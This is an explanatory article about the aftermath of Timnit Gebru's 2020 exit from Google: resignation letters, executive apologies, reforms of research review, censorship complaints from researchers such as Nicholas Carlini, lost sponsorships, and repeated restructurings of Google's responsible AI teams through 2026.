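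*An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains both of their resignation letters. "I am quitting because I'm tired," Hanna wrote. She described meetings in which senior managers yelled at her and her colleagues for pointing out harm that Google's products were doing. According to Hanna, Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. An executive once told staff that the division had too few Black women to report their answers to the annual workplace survey without risking their anonymity. Dean had claimed that a wide range of experts, including social scientists, took part in publication review. Hanna called this "laughable" because she was one of only a handful of social scientists on staff.

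Dylan Baker's letter is about employees' influence more generally. Baker joined in 2017 through a fixed-term programme that paid less than an ordinary engineering job, and tried for some time to give the company the benefit of the doubt. By 2022, Baker thought executives saw no reason to let staff shape Google's direction if that got in the way of growth. Both letters praise the Ethical AI team itself. Baker had never felt "so valued, trusted, and encouraged" at work.

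### What became of Croak's organisation

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, which implies it already had about 100. About a dozen of them had been on Mitchell and Gebru's team. Dylan Baker, who was still at Google, told Tech Brew (2021) that adding staff "under these conditions is nothing but posturing".

It is hard to tell whether Google kept its promise to double the AI ethics team. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a March 2022 post on Google's blog, put the number at more than 200 people, but this combined Croak's organisation with Jen Gennai's separate Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles. That June, a reporter asked for figures for Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Google gave none, and Croak said only that the teams were growing. Hanna said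 the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", although she had left four months earlier.

By this time the organisation was called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Doshi argued that the merger had given the work more structure and made it more visible to Google's leadership. Teams could now set goals together, and they were working to partly automate the Ethical AI team's model cards. But Hanna said the group's remit had not grown. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there whom Google had just put on leave, thought the company was "heading in the right direction" and said that YouTube and some other teams asked for ethics reviews. Most others did so only if the researchers could persuade them that a review would improve the product. Reviews were optional, and a refusal did not stop a launch. Dylan Baker doubted that more money or staff would change who held power: "If they wanted to fire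 everybody tomorrow, they could."

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. According to Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which began reporting to another executive, James Manyika. Dean became chief scientist for both divisions, so he no longer ran the division that contained Croak's group, though he still had a say in its research.

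Google reorganised its responsible AI work again in 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai left and 90% of the Responsible Innovation team moved to trust and safety. In April, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This partly answered the complaint that ethics researchers were too far from the products, but it also placed them inside the organisation whose models they were supposed to question.

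It is unclear how much of Croak's own group moved. Google Research's *Responsible AI* page lists her team in that division. In August 2026, TIME's *Marian Croak* still gave her title as vice-president for responsible AI and human-centred technology, while NCWIT's *Marian Rogers Croak* lists her as leading "Human Centered AI and Foundational ML". Pichai had left basic machine learning research, among other subjects, with Google Research, so Croak probably stayed there. She told TIME, which has a technology partnership with Google, that she wanted people to compare AI models by how users feel about them and by their "cultural intelligence", as well as by technical tests.

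In August 2026, the month Dean left Google to start a company, news also came that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Employees worried that the team would lose some independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access. It is not clear how many of the 90, if any, came from the teams that Croak took over in 2021.

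## Dean's apology, the promised reforms and the lasting criticism

Google apologised twice over Gebru's exit, both times in emails to staff. Sundar Pichai wrote the first on 9 December 2020, a week after she left. Jeff Dean wrote the second on 19 February 2021, after the company finished reviewing her departure, and announced several policy changes in the same email.

### Pichai's memo

In a memo printed in full in The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020), Pichai wrote that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and made some employees wonder whether they belonged at the company. He said he was sorry for that. He accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily", and told underrepresented staff that it should not be their job to push the company to improve. He also promised a review of "everything from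 de-escalation strategies to new processes".

Pichai was therefore apologising for the effect of Gebru's exit on other employees. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* points out that he did not call the exit a firing or a resignation, and Gizmodo noted that he never suggested Google had been wrong to part with her.

Gebru saw "no plans for accountability" in Pichai's memo, according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). She read it as regret for how things had played out, but not for what Google had done to her. She particularly disliked its mention of de-escalation, and asked Google not to paint her as an "angry Black woman". Bradbury's *Google CEO's apology for Timnit Gebru firing misses the mark* quotes Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, complaining that Pichai had presented the firing as "something akin to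 a weather event". Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after raising her own complaints, told Axios that Pinterest had put out almost the same memo about her.

Pichai had some excuse for being vague, since he had only just ordered the review and could not yet announce its result, but Dean did not have that excuse in February.

### Dean's message

Dean apologized to staff, saying Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). He said he had heard what Gebru's exit meant to women in technology, Black people and others who cared about responsible AI. He regretted that it had made some of them question whether they belonged.

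Dean's apology went a little further than Pichai's because it covered Google's own conduct as well as the effect on staff, but he apologised only for a lack of sensitivity. By his own account, he and Megan Kacholia had made the decision about the paper, yet neither he nor Pichai said whether it was right. Neither withdrew the claim that Gebru had resigned, and Simonite found Google still making it that June. Dean also did not apologise to Gebru herself, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, although her former team had asked him and Kacholia to do so in December.

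Google declined to say what its review had found, so the review did not publicly establish who had objected to the paper or why the company ended Gebru's employment overnight. The changes Dean announced included a check on sensitive exits, which Google would probably not have added if the reviewers had found nothing wrong with the way it handled Gebru's.

Gebru replied on Twitter that she had "expected nothing more". She wrote that three months after she had sent an email and lost her job, the company was proposing "some of the things I presumably got fired asking for" but had still held nobody accountable. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) prints the tweet in full. She had a point, since she had asked for leaders to answer for their record on diversity and for a more open review of research, and Dean promised something on both. But he did not agree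 to tell her who had reviewed her paper, which was one of her conditions for staying.

KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reports that an unnamed Google employee called Dean's note "a non-apology" and told CNN, "I have no faith in it." Google fired Margaret Mitchell later the same day.

### Executive reviews, exits and retention

Dean said that Google would count diversity and inclusion in the performance reviews of vice presidents and above. Axios reported that part of their pay would depend on it, but a Reuters report in Deccan Herald said the company did not immediately explain what it would measure or how pay would change. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had for years rejected proposals from shareholders and employees to tie executives' pay to diversity goals. Irene Knapp, a former employee who had argued for one such proposal at the 2018 shareholder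 meeting, was pleased but called the change "a bare minimum". Simonite thought Google was perhaps quietly conceding Gebru's point, in her email to Brain Women and Allies, that nobody held leaders to account for poor hiring figures.

It is hard to tell what the reviews achieved. Pichai had already said in June 2020 that Google would raise the representation of underrepresented groups among its leaders by 30% by 2025. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024 the share of Black people in leadership rose from 2.6% to 5.1%, and the share of women from 26.7% to 32.8%. It also reports that Google dropped some of its hiring targets in February 2025, after President Trump ordered government contractors to end diversity programmes he considered illegal. Alphabet also removed a sentence about its commitment to diversity from its annual report. It is unclear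 whether executives' reviews still take diversity into account.

Dean's second promise was that human resources specialists would review "sensitive" departures. In Gebru's case, a specialist might at least have asked Kacholia why her departure had to happen so fast. But the specialist would also have worked for Google, so the review was more likely to prevent a hasty dismissal than an unfair one.

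He also said Google would more than double the staff who work on employee retention. The increase partly extended a commitment from June 2020 and included a larger team for disputes between workers and their managers.

At the end of the year, Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) described what the company had done after "a prominent researcher left Google". Google said it had appointed specialists to review certain sensitive exits, more than doubled the retention team, updated its research review for greater "consistency and transparency" and merged its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak. The list omits the executive reviews, gives no figures for the retention team and does not describe the new research process, so readers could not judge how well the promised changes worked.

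### The "sensitive topics" checks

The reform of publication review mattered most to researchers. Google had tightened its review process in 2020, some months before Gebru and Emily Bender began their paper. Reuters revealed this three weeks after Gebru left, in a story that Insurance Journal republished as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

The ordinary review looked for problems such as trade secrets. Under the new procedure, which three employees said had begun in June, researchers also had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up a "sensitive" topic. Dozens of topics counted as sensitive, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, facial analysis and bias in Google's services. Google explained on an internal web page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational,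 regulatory or legal issues. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper went through this procedure.

Reuters found three papers that Google had asked authors to change:

- A paper on recommendation software, the kind that YouTube uses to choose videos. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from "the real challenges". A draft had listed concerns such as disinformation and political polarisation. In the published version the authors wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. They had also removed all references to Google products.
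- A paper on software for understanding foreign languages. According to a source, its authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the reviewers' request.
- A paper showing that large language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. The authors took out a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

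Google published the paper on leaked data, and the other two also came out, though the recommendation paper did not credit its Google researchers. As far as these cases show, a "sensitive" review usually led to a milder paper, not an order to withdraw it. Mitchell, then still at Google, told Reuters that if the company blocked suitable work on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review", it had a serious censorship problem.

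### Carlini's email

On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper on leaked data, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Reuters obtained the email, and Zee Business' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reproduces much of the Reuters story. Carlini wrote that the lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". When a lawyer makes academics sound nicer about something they find worrying, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in."

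Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no problem with the topic but had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

That is a reasonable explanation for some of the edits. "Breach" can have a legal meaning, and a plaintiff could quote Google's own researchers on copyright in court. But "dangers" and "concerns" are not legal terms, and avoiding inaccurate legal claims doesn't require removing the name of a Google product. Carlini's explanation fits those edits better.

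### What Google changed about publication

Google Research held a staff meeting on the day of Dean's apology, and Reuters heard a recording. Dean told staff that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director who had joined the previous September, to clarify the rules. In remarks about research critical of Google, carried by ARY News, Ghahramani told staff that the company needed to be "comfortable with that discomfort".

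Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire that would assess a project's risks and guide its authors through the reviews. It would come into general use by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Johnson also said a consulting firm would carry out a racial equity assessment of the AI organisation, and she expected its recommendations to be "pretty hard".

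In his written message, Dean promised a single process from start to finish, with clear guidance on who was accountable at each step and on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite this last phrase meant that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts in the company.

The new process probably helped most researchers, and it partly provided the clear guidelines that the December petition had asked for. But a paper like Gebru's, on a technology that Google was putting into its search engine, would now have more internal reviewers. The main question had always been whether the ethics researchers could criticise technologies that Google used in its products, and Bloomberg pointed out that Dean did not answer it.

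Google held firmly to its original order, and Mitchell's real name stayed off the Stochastic Parrots paper. When the paper appeared online in early 2021, it listed a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" with no Google affiliation. Mitchell said through a lawyer that her real name had been removed because of a company order.

Carlini stayed for another four years, then left in March 2025 for Anthropic, a competitor. Carlini (2025) explained his decision in a public note, *Career Update*, writing that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined in 2018. He thought scientists should be able to write without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which sounds much like his 2021 complaint. He blamed the leadership of DeepMind, which had merged with Google Brain, and did not name Dean. He is one researcher, and his work on security flaws may meet more resistance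 than most. Still, his account makes it doubtful that the 2021 reforms solved the problem for long.

### Lost sponsorships and a refused grant

Outside researchers cared less about Google's new procedures than about whether to keep taking its money. Just over a week after Mitchell's firing, the ACM Conference for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, one of its sponsorship chairs, told VentureBeat that Google's sponsorship in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". The organisers were not neutral, since Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs. The suspension was also limited, covering only one year's conference, and DeepMind, another company owned by Google's parent, was a sponsor too.

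Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down $60,000 that Google offered him on 10 March 2021 to study how companies were using AI meant to detect emotions. "My first thought was, 'I have to turn it down'," he told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ. He wanted to support Gebru, Mitchell and the members of their team who were still at Google. When he applied in December, he had thought of the team as a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do. He told Simonite that companies had become "less able to coexist with internal critical research" as the field began to raise bigger questions.

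In May, three groups that support underrepresented researchers also ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and the recruiter April Curley, and said they could not reconcile Google's actions with their missions until it addressed the harm. They asked Google to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. This must have been uncomfortable for Dean, who had posed for selfies at the first Black in AI workshop and later supported the group.

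In April, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. They also called on companies to set up channels for whistleblowers. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation whom Gebru had encouraged early in her career, told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

### Dean's answers to his critics

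The sponsors and grant-holders mostly protested against Google as a company. Inside Google, Dean drew more personal criticism because he ran the division and had publicly defended the decision. Some members of the research group told Bloomberg that he and other leaders had racial and gender "blind spots", despite their progressive reputations.

The reputation had some basis. In 2016 a foundation Dean runs with his wife gave five universities $2 million each for programmes to make science and engineering more diverse. The gifts make it harder to believe that he was simply indifferent to diversity, though they don't contradict the criticism of how he used his authority when women in his division complained.

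Dean's defence was mainly about accuracy. "We want responsible AI and ethical AI investigations," he said at the February meeting, giving the environmental impact of technology as an example of a suitable subject. He objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. The data in question was evidently the carbon estimate that he and his co-authors corrected in print two months later. Gebru defended the citation and told Reuters it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about work that many of its peers had cited.

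In May 2021, Dean admitted to CNET that Google had suffered a real "reputational hit" over the firings, but said it had to "move past" them. "We are not shy of criticism of our own products," he said, as long as the critics kept to the facts and gave "appropriate treatment" to the range of work Google was doing. The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* quotes these remarks.

Few researchers would object to that condition in principle, but Google would decide whether a critic had met it. In Gebru's case, the people who decided had not let her read their reasons.

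Dean spoke to CNET during Google's annual developer conference, where Pichai had presented LaMDA, a new language model for conversation. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute wrote that teams prepare such announcements for months, so the plan had been in place when Google fired Gebru. The conference was more than five months after the firing, so her timing does not quite work, but Google was certainly already investing heavily in the technology. Gebru called the presentation "ethics washing". Bender told The Verge that if Google had really been facing the risks in the paper, it had "deliberately deprived themselves of highly relevant expertise" by firing two of its authors.

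In the blog post on LaMDA, Ghahramani and a colleague acknowledged that language models can pick up biases and repeat hateful or misleading text. According to Google's progress report for 2021, a council of senior executives considered large language models that year. The council allowed research to continue "cautiously" and ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under its AI principles. Google was thus taking some of the same risks seriously, but its executives were weighing them in private.

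### Dean's later career

Dean continued to rise at Google after the affair. He became chief scientist in 2023 and then one of the technical leads of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. In that role he helped direct the largest project yet of the kind that Gebru and her co-authors had questioned.

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Dean was leaving. He and three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had founded Discovery Loop, a company that plans to use AI for scientific and engineering research. It had no staff or office yet, according to Constantin's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026). Le had been one of Dean's co-authors on the paper that corrected the carbon estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Pichai praised Dean's "incredible 27-year run" and that Google invested in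 the new company.

Gebru has not changed her account either. On her Mastodon profile, she writes that Google fired her for "writing about the dangers of large language models" and for drawing attention to discrimination at work. She also advertises preorders there for *Deep Unlearning*, which she describes as a memoir and manifesto for technology that serves communities.
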